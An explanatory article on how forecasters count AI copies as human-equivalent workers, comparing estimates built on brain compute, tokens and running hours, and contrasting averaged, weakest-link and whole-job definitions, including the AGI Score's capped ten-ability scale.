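# What counts as one human-equivalent AI worker: average skill, weakest skill or whole job

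## What does it mean to call an AI copy one worker?

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI work that equals the work of one full-time person. Forecasters use the unit to convert a stock of computer chips into a number of workers, but they disagree on what counts as one worker. Current AI systems are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the count depends on how forecasters treat those differences.

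People count copies because software is cheap to copy, so if one running AI counts as one person, a data center running many copies counts as a population. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses this reasoning. It starts with a system that can do "more-or-less the same intellectual tasks as a human" and then multiplies it.

### Copies, tokens and tasks

A model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A copy is one running session of a model. Many copies of the same model can run at once, each doing a different job.

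Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, which the user never sees but OpenAI bills as output. A copy that gives a one-line answer may have generated pages of text first, so a token count is a poor guide to how much useful work the copy did.

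Running time has the same fault. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent is a copy that carries out a job in many steps, with tools such as a code editor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether the agent succeeds or fails. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed a person to step in at least once. The 3.1 figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for each human one, which would require comparing what the copies get done with what a person gets done.

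An AI copy can be compared with a human worker on single tasks or on a whole occupation. A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as drafting a memo or fixing a bug. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one person does under one job title, to a standard an employer accepts. These tasks can vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

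Calling an AI copy one worker means comparing it with a reference human, the person whose work sets the standard. That person might be a median adult, a contractor a firm could hire for the job, or one of the best professionals in the field.

### One week of office work

This example compares a hypothetical AI office worker with a competent human in the same job who works 40 hours a week, the usual meaning of one full-time equivalent. The job involves four tasks each week.

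| Task | Share of the person's hours | Hours in the week | AI's speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and drafting | 40% | 16 | 10 times |
| Coding | 30% | 12 | 5 times |
| Checking facts | 20% | 8 | 1 time |
| Keeping a project on course for weeks | 10% | 4 | 0.1 times |

The speeds refer to work of equal quality. At 10 times the person's speed, one copy takes an hour to finish an analysis that takes the person ten hours. At 0.1 times, the copy needs ten hours to do what the person does in one.

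An AI copy that drafts quickly but is bad at keeping a project on course can count as several workers, one or none, depending on the definition. An averaged score lets its strengths offset its weaknesses, so it counts as several workers. Under a weakest-link rule, it rates no higher than its worst task, so it falls short of one worker however fast it drafts. Under an occupation-level definition, it counts as one worker if it can do the whole job to the employer's standard, which depends on what happens to the project when the copy runs it badly.

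The profile is tidier than real ones, though it resembles them. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave it a set of hard jobs, which he describes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about coming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, but suspected that it would need a few hours of human help each week, which is the kind of work in the bottom row of the table.

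OpenAI's own staff saw a similar spread. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October the company's agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, and in 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. These success rates do not convert directly into speeds like those in the table. An agent that succeeds one time in four could still save a lot of labour if failures are easy to spot and a second attempt often works, but it may save none if each failure takes an engineer a morning to find.

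A single speed per task also hides uneven performance within the task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience that a model answers one question correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Such a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because the user cannot predict where it will fail. An office that had the invented worker draft at 10 times human speed might have much more than eight hours of facts to check.

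People have uneven skills too, but employers can easily count each person as one worker, partly because human skills tend to be related. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one kind of skill in a person can often predict ability at similar skills, which does not hold for present AI. A manager who sees a new employee analyse a budget well can guess that the employee will also notice a wrong figure in a report. That guess is much less safe for an AI copy, so a good result on a few tasks is much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the job.

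The usual word for such a profile is "jagged". It comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment on highly skilled workers by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, first posted in September 2023. The "frontier" separates tasks that AI does easily from tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond its abilities. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, AI improved workers' performance by as much as 40% on tasks inside the frontier and lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on tasks outside it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the later phrase "jagged intelligence" to a July 2024 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about models that could solve complex mathematics problems but could also get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied by pointing out the earlier paper, and Karpathy said he might have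 come across it. By November 2026, AI companies were using the word in their own reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to the September report of the same name, is subtitled *The jagged frontier*.

### The three choices inside "human level"

Calling an AI human-level involves choosing a list of tasks, a reference human and a way of combining the results, though these choices often go unstated. Mollick makes all three in one line of his article. He takes artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI with the breadth and level of human mental ability, to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. The task list is intellectual computer work, which Mollick points out leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. The reference human is an expert. The second "most" gives the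 rule for combining results, which is that a system passes if it does well on most of the tasks, however badly it does on the rest. Mollick judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this test.

The task list can come from several places. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses three. The first is the study of human mental abilities, above all the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which uses test scores to sort abilities such as reasoning and memory into some ten to twenty broad groups. That list is short and orderly, but without research linking the two, a good score on a mental ability may be a poor guide to an AI's practical work. The second is catalogues of practical skills. The American database O*NET has 232 work activities and the European catalogue ESCO has about 14,000 skills, so a list drawn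 from them is closer to real jobs but too long to test in full. The third is records of what people already use AI for. Morris and colleagues object that such records lag behind events. For counting workers, a list built from these records will also overstate AI's ability, because people tend to hand over the tasks that AI does well.

Researchers disagree about how to pick from the catalogues. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields of work by their share of the economy or by the O*NET scheme. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from eleven fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and it deliberately omits government and real estate. That selection suits the benchmark's stated purpose of tracking the most advanced models, but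 it would be a bad basis for estimating how many ordinary office employees a data centre could stand in for.

Even among technical subjects, which subjects are included can change how AI systems rank. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone.

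The effect of the reference human shows up in a small calculation by Morris and colleagues. They express an AI's result on each task as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average:

z = (AI's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They then cap the result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one very large strength does not outweigh everything else. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02.

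Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method, but their example uses two different reference humans. The mathematics average comes from strong young mathematicians, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle average represents people in general. Few ordinary adults could solve many AIME problems, so compared with them, the same score of 13.2 would almost certainly reach the z-score cap of 3. The mean of the two z-scores would then rise from 0.49 to 0.99, even though the model had answered no more questions correctly.

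Combining the same two numbers in different ways gives different results. Their mean puts Gemini 2.5 Pro about half a standard deviation above the human average, while their minimum puts it a full standard deviation below. Morris and colleagues want any such summary reported with a measure of spread. They use the standard deviation of the z-scores, which is zero when an AI is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind, on every task. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and falls to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the newer model scored 75% on the puzzles. A system can be what they call "human-level on average" and still have a profile that no human has.

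Two verdicts on the same AI system can disagree for reasons other than the rule used to combine its scores, as Epoch AI's tests show. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models averaged 65% of the points on the grading sheet, which does not make either model 65% of an employee. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, although two of them held the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

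The index and the office test differ in all three choices. The index merges results from benchmarks into one number, and according to Hong and colleagues, benchmarks often compare AI with earlier AI instead of with people. The office test uses the tasks of one small organisation, takes its staff as the reference human and sets a threshold that the work must reach. Nobody can tell from the disagreement alone how much of it comes from the tasks, the standard or the arithmetic. Finding out requires keeping two of the choices fixed and changing the third, which is possible with the invented office worker because its four tasks and its reference human are fixed.

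## How do existing estimates turn chips into a number of workers?

Published estimates of the size of an AI workforce rest on one division:

number of workers = computing power available ÷ computing power one worker needs

Forecasters estimate the top half of the fraction, the amount of hardware, from chip sales, company spending or factory output. The results are uncertain, but there is a true number of chips. There is no such number for the bottom half, the computing power per worker, so forecasters must choose how to express one person's work in a unit that also applies to a computer, such as steps of arithmetic, tokens or hours of running time. That choice defines a worker, and it matters as much as the hardware. Cutting the computing power per worker to a tenth raises the count as much as having ten times more chips.

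### Counting in brains

Karnofsky's estimate, in his 2022 essay for Cold Takes, uses figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI would need by comparison with living things, above all the human brain. Karnofsky supposes that a human-level system arrives around 2036 and that training it takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. One copy then needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. Once training is over, the same computers can run copies instead:

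10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The owner could therefore run around 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky's estimate defines one worker as a system that can do anything a human could do working remotely from a computer. He is describing a future system, so he can assume that every copy meets this standard, and the problem of uneven skills doesn't come up. To apply his count to a present model, someone would first have to show that the model meets the standard. He also defines the reference human rather loosely. He starts from remote workers in general, then suggests that each copy might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists and quantitative traders.

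Karnofsky assumes that running each worker takes 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central figure with the same training run lowers the count to 30 million. But he notes that the report's central assumptions taken together would give a higher total than his, so the low compute figure alone does not make his estimate generous.

He counts each copy as one person, and gets 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. This comparison suits his argument, which is about whether AI copies could overpower humanity. But it undercounts their labour, because a copy that runs for a year works day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee on a 40-hour week works 2,080 of them before holidays, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as nearly 1.3 billion employees.

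### Counting in tokens

Because language models produce their work in tokens, forecasters can also divide by a person's reading, speech or thought, expressed in tokens. In October 2025 Epoch AI used this method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with GPT-5, then its leading model.

Epoch AI's numerator was the number of tokens GPT-5 produced in a day, which it estimated in two ways. The first estimate was based on hardware. OpenAI probably had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models, and these could carry out around 10²⁵ FLOP a day at realistic rates of use. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for customers who build GPT-5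 into their own software, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a person thinks in a workday. It used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute instead of counting words spoken or written, because people think far more than they say. Over an eight-hour day that makes 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives roughly 80 million workers.

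That figure is based on the assumption that a GPT-5 token is worth the same as a token of human thought. To avoid this assumption, Epoch AI used software tasks from METR, an organisation that times people on tasks and tests whether AI models can do them. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks would use 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would cover a day's work for 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

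The combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI kept both methods because neither holds for every kind of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed method would assign to a human translator for the same work.

### How much work a token does

The gap between 80 million and the lower figures comes from how much work a model gets out of each token compared with a person. If a person needs 240,000 tokens for a day's work and GPT-5 needs 800,000, the model's ability per token is 0.3. If GPT-5 needs 8 million, it is 0.03. The division then becomes:

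number of workers = tokens available × ability per token ÷ tokens one person uses

With an ability per token of 0.03, the count falls from 80 million workers to 2.4 million. The divisor should include the inverse of this ability, which is the number of AI tokens needed to replace one human token. A forecaster can easily multiply the divisor by 0.03 instead, which would raise the count to more than 2.6 billion and make less able models seem to supply more workers.

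Ability per token also differs between kinds of work, as the translation example shows, so a forecaster who wants one figure for a whole worker has to combine several. An averaged score, which takes the mean across fields and treats a system as human-level if that mean is about 1, can give the wrong number of tokens per worker. Suppose a job has two halves, each of which takes a person 100 tokens of thought. A model with an ability per token of 1.8 in one half and 0.2 in the other averages 1, so it would count as one worker for every 200 tokens. But it would need 56 tokens for the first half and 500 for the second, or 556 in all. The estimated number of workers would be almost three times too high, even though the model can do both halves.

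### The same chips under different anchors

Epoch AI also applied the older method to OpenAI's hardware. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a daily supply of 10²⁵ FLOP can run about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. It says this is around 500 times fewer than the token-based estimate of 7 million, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the brain method counts brains that run 24 hours a day, while the token method counts people who work eight. The 116,000 brains are equivalent to about 350,000 eight-hour workers, a twentieth of the token-based median of 7 million. Using Karnofsky's lower figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for a brain would raise that to 3.5 million, half the median. The two methods give such different results mainly because nobody knows how much computing power matches a brain.

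Estimates also differ in the word rate they use. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed. That implies people think at 600 words a minute, while Epoch AI used 380. A forecaster could also use reading speed, about 240 words a minute for a typical adult, or typing speed, about 50. The table applies each of these anchors to OpenAI's 2025 supply of 19 trillion tokens or 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Every row uses eight-hour days.

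| What one worker amounts to | Needed for one day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 350,000 |
| A brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP a second | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.5 million |
| Software tasks at 1 million tokens an hour | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| Software tasks at 100,000 tokens an hour | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| Thinking at 600 words a minute | 384,000 tokens | 50 million |
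| Thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Reading at 240 words a minute | 154,000 tokens | 120 million |
| Typing at 50 words a minute | 32,000 tokens | 590 million |

The largest count is about 1,700 times the smallest, even though both assume the same chips and model. Typing speed gives the most workers because it leaves out nearly all the thinking behind what a person types, and a copy of GPT-5 limited to 32,000 tokens a day would have to leave it out too. The brain rows assume software that uses computing power as well as a brain does, which GPT-5 may not do. The software rows are the most defensible estimates of labour because they start from tasks whose results someone can check, but they cover only one kind of work and differ from each other by a factor of ten.

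### Only the tasks AI can do

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI could deploy 7 million workers also covers only the tasks that AI could already perform. One worker therefore means a person's daily output of those tasks. In the invented office of the previous section, the analysis, the coding and perhaps the fact-checking would count. The weeks-long project might be left out, in which case the AI's worst task would not affect the number of workers.

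Epoch AI is open about this condition and warns against concluding that 7 million people are about to lose their jobs. But the condition is easy to forget when the estimate is compared with a real workforce. The article compares its 7 million with the 2.1 million employees of the world's largest employer, a world working population about a hundred times larger than the estimate, and the staff of the leading AI companies, who probably number around 10,000. The last comparison is the most striking, at 700 digital workers for each employee. That may not be enough to transform AI research, because the ratio holds only for the parts of the research that GPT-5 could do in 2025. If the remaining parts have to wait for people, more copies will not speed them up.

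The condition should matter less as AI learns to do more tasks, because the list of tasks it can do will come closer to the whole of a person's work. Epoch AI expects its calculation to become more directly meaningful as this happens. The calculation may eventually understate AI's economic effect, because AI will also do tasks that no human could.

### Copies and speed as separate numbers

The estimates described so far multiply everything into one figure, but Dean gives the number of AI copies and their speed separately. His forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop. In it, the leading AI company runs about 1 million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Because the forecast assumes the copies are superintelligent, this count, like Karnofsky's, doesn't need to be adjusted for weak skills.

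Multiplying a million copies by 50 times human speed gives the equivalent of 50 million people thinking around the clock, but that total leaves out how fast each copy works, which matters for many kinds of work. Fifty million copies at human speed could do many separate jobs at once, but they would take as long as people do to finish a job whose steps have to follow one another. A million copies at 50 times human speed could finish that job in a fiftieth of the time, as long as nothing outside the computer slowed them down.

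Dean also chooses how much of the company's computing power to divide among copies, a step that other forecasters tend to pass over. His 1 million copies use only 6% of it. He expects about 35% to go to the experiments that the AI researchers run, and another 20% to producing training data. Karnofsky gives copies all the computing power that went into training, which is reasonable if they do office work. But copies that do AI research also need chips for their experiments, so the computing power that one worker needs depends partly on the job.

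### Counting in hours

The largest recent estimate uses hours. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, ask how many agents, each a copy of a model that runs without a break, could run on the AI chips that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model and the text it is working on close to the processor, limits how many of these chips the industry can make. Li, who wrote the full report, therefore converted projected shipments of memory into a number of GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and multiplied that by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

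Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as about 30 to 170 million agents at once, using the most capable models. The conversion into employees takes one step. A week has 168 hours, against the employee's 40:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

An agent that never stops therefore works as many hours a week as 4.2 full-time employees. Multiplying the unrounded numbers of agents, which must be near 33 million and 171 million, by 4.2 gives the published total of roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, Li and Bye put the number of knowledge workers in the United States at 100 million.

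This estimate counts every 40 hours that a session is switched on as one worker, whether or not the session produces anything useful. Li and Bye say that their comparison counts "working hours alone", and add that agents can work much faster than people, with results that vary in quality. An agent that drafts at ten times human speed counts the same as one that drafts at a tenth of human speed, so the number could be too high or too low as a measure of finished work.

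Switching models shows that this measure has little to do with ability. Li and Bye calculate that the same chips could run the cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, the most demanding of five models in the comparison. By this count, a data centre owner who switched from Fable to DeepSeek would have at least 30 times as many workers. Whether more work got done would depend on how much DeepSeek could finish in an hour, which the count leaves out.

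The estimate also describes what the chips could support, but delays in building data centres could keep some of them out of use, and there may not be enough demand to run every session day and night. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, companies will have to cut their prices or leave much of this capacity unused.

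Agent capacity can also grow faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia reported that one GB300 chip sustained 57.5 agents at once on a coding test, compared with 1.4 for an older H200. A forecaster who scaled up last year's number of agents by the growth in raw computing power would greatly underestimate this year's number, because the computing power each agent needs has been falling.

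### Hours that OpenAI measured

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday also counts hours, but it measures use rather than capacity. OpenAI reports that before June 2026, the total running time of its research staff's agents was below total human labour. The ratio therefore more than tripled by mid-August, but the amount of finished research did not necessarily grow as much.

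At eight hours per workday, 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time, or about one copy running around the clock on each day that a researcher works. A copy that runs around the clock counts as three workers if the forecaster compares a 24-hour day with an eight-hour shift. It counts as 4.2 if the forecaster, like Li and Bye, compares a 168-hour week with a 40-hour one, because the weekly comparison includes the weekend. Neither conversion is wrong, but comparing OpenAI's ratio with Epoch AI's total requires using the same one for both.

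The ratio also covers a whole organisation, whose members use agents very unevenly. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A small group of heavy users may therefore account for much of the running time, and the typical researcher may have much less than three extra workdays of agent time.

The number of agents depends on how the software divides a job. OpenAI also counts how many agents its researchers run at the same time, including subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its task. If a researcher asks for a bug fix, one agent might check the possible causes in turn, or it might start ten subagents to check them all at once. Using subagents may well be faster, but it raises the count from one agent to eleven for the same bug fix.

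## What does an averaged skill score measure?

An averaged skill score turns results on many abilities into one number. If an AI scores s₁ on one ability, s₂ on another and so on, and each ability has a weight w, then:

average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that add up to 1

Anyone who calculates an averaged skill score has to decide which abilities to include, how much each one counts and how to express them all in the same unit. Averaging also lets strengths offset weaknesses, a property that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) calls "compensability" and treats as a fundamental limitation of how researchers measure AGI.

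The invented office worker shows how much these decisions matter. With the four office tasks as the list, the person's hours as the weights and speed relative to the person as the unit, the average is:

(0.4 × 10) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 5.71

One copy therefore counts as nearly six workers. Drafting accounts for 4 of the 5.71 and the weeks-long project for only 0.01, so a copy that could not run the project at all would still count as 5.7 workers. Weighting the four tasks equally would lower the average to about 4 without changing what the copy can do.

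### A definition built on human mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed averaged definition of human-level AI. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a "well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental skills and its level at each.

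CHC theory supplies the list of skills. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Tests that group together in this way probably draw on a shared ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes the theory as having three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow skills, such as remembering which name goes with which face. The middle level contains around 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top level is a general factor, g, which reflects the tendency of people who are good at one kind of mental task to be good at others.

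The theory rests on more than a century of test results, and almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, openly or not. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-validated model of human cognition, though they point readers to psychologists who dispute parts of it. The team chose ten broad abilities and gave each a 10% weight in an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where a system that reaches 100% counts as an AGI.

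| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Single letters up to whole documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that learned routines do not solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
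| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for later sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

### How a model earns its points

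Each broad ability is divided into narrower ones worth a few points each, and a model earns most of these points by passing a threshold. In science, for example, it earns one point for a 5, the top mark, on the American AP exam in physics, chemistry or biology, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit. It earns a second point for a 5 in another of these subjects. A third 5 adds no points, because the aim is to check for a reasonable knowledge of science.

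The test of induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a visual pattern. A model gets 1 point for reaching the 50th percentile of human scores, 2 for reaching the 90th, and none for scoring below the 50th. It takes the test once with pictures and once with the same kind of puzzle in words, for up to 4 points.

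Long-term memory storage has the strictest conditions. The examiner gives the model something to remember, closes the session and asks about it in a new one, usually after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience. The material includes a phone number, the faces and names of several people, a 3,000-word story and a short mathematical proof. Some tests have a delay of a week. For example, a user might tell the model how to sign off emails to a partner, and the model must still do so a week later without a reminder. The examiner also turns off tools such as internet search.

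The definition lists tasks rather than fixed questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This should help it outlast benchmarks that developers train their models to pass. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the originals. But they accept that different graders may reach different totals, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

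The reference human also changes from test to test. A model earns the point for listing uses of a pencil in a minute if it matches a typical well-educated adult. Full marks for induction require reaching the 90th percentile, and full marks in mathematics require competition algebra and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees. So when Todd equates 100% with the human level in *Do we already have AGI?*, he is referring to an unusually accomplished human. Most graduates would probably score lower. An employer who counted an AI as one worker only once it reached 100% would be holding it to a standard that many of the firm's own staff could not meet.

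### Where GPT-5 gained and lost points

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing accounted for 19 of those points. By this grading, GPT-4 had no ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It also could not process sound, while GPT-5 earned full marks for transcribing speech.

Three abilities did not improve, including memory storage and retrieval. Neither model could store anything new between sessions, and both scored 4 for retrieval because they produced ideas quickly but often invented facts. The test for invented facts is worth 4 points, and passing it requires an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of them. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 22 were in the three kinds of memory.

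GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates far faster than people do, but it scores only 3 for speed. Speed has ten parts worth 1 point each, and GPT-5 failed the seven that involve tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer. A model that writes ten times as fast as a person also earns the same single point as one that writes at human speed. That is reasonable in a test of whether an AI has human abilities, but a forecaster who wants to know how many people's work a copy can do needs to account for the tenfold difference.

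These scores are now out of date, and there are no official ones for 2026 models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A month later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's profile to represent the best models.

Results on related tests suggest that newer models would do better on some parts. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 1 for adaptation, the ability to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and drop it when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this test to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*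 reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness (the software that connects a model to tools and memory) and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness. Earlier leading models had scored about 1%.

That is a very large advance, but adaptation counts for only 1 point out of 100. Forrester adds that what Astra learned "dies with the run", so it would not help with long-term storage, which counts for 10. A total of 57% is almost certainly too low for the best models of late 2026, but nobody can work out the right figure from separate results like these.

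### An average that becomes a weakest-link rule

No ability can earn more than 10 points, however far a model exceeds the human standard. If x₁ to x₁₀ are a model's levels on the ten abilities, and 1 is the standard for each, a simplified version of the score is:

AGI Score = 10% × [min(x₁, 1) + min(x₂, 1) + … + min(x₁₀, 1)]

The term min(x, 1) means x or 1, whichever is smaller. Ten such terms add up to 10 only if each equals 1, so a model reaches 100% only when it meets the standard on every ability. Under this definition, progress is measured by an average, but whether a model counts as AGI depends on its weakest ability. Without the cap at 1, a model at twice the human level on five abilities and at zero on the other five would average 1, or 100%, but its AGI Score would be 50%.

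The same ceiling changes the result for the invented office worker. If no task can count for more than the person's own speed, the average falls from 5.71 to:

(0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.91

This copy falls short of one worker because of the weeks-long project, and drafting faster cannot close the gap. But 0.91 still looks like most of a worker, which may be badly wrong if the employer is filling the job mainly to have someone run the project.

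A high score below 100% can hide a complete failure in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall, with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage. It would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited its use. A system with 9 points out of 10 on every ability would also score 90%, but would be very different to work with. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

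How much the total reveals about the weakest ability follows from simple arithmetic. Nine abilities can supply at most 90 points, so the tenth must supply the rest:

points for the weakest ability ≥ total − 90

A total of 99 guarantees at least 9 points out of 10 on every ability, and a total of 95 guarantees at least 5. A total of 90 or below guarantees no minimum score on any single ability, so GPT-5's 57% could include a zero on any one ability, or on several.

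This matters for forecasts that use the score. In October 2025 Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's article, he said newer models had made him more confident. A model above 95% must have more than half marks on every broad ability, but it could still fail a narrower one completely. For example, a model that failed the test for invented facts and passed everything else would score 96%, and an office that used it would still have to check what it wrote.

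### Bottlenecks and the tools that hide them

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. They consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most important bottleneck, because a model without it must relearn the context of its work in every session. Khoja and Hiscott describe the whole system as arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". The reasoning behind the definition is therefore closer to a weakest-link rule than the averaging it uses, at least until the total gets near 100%.

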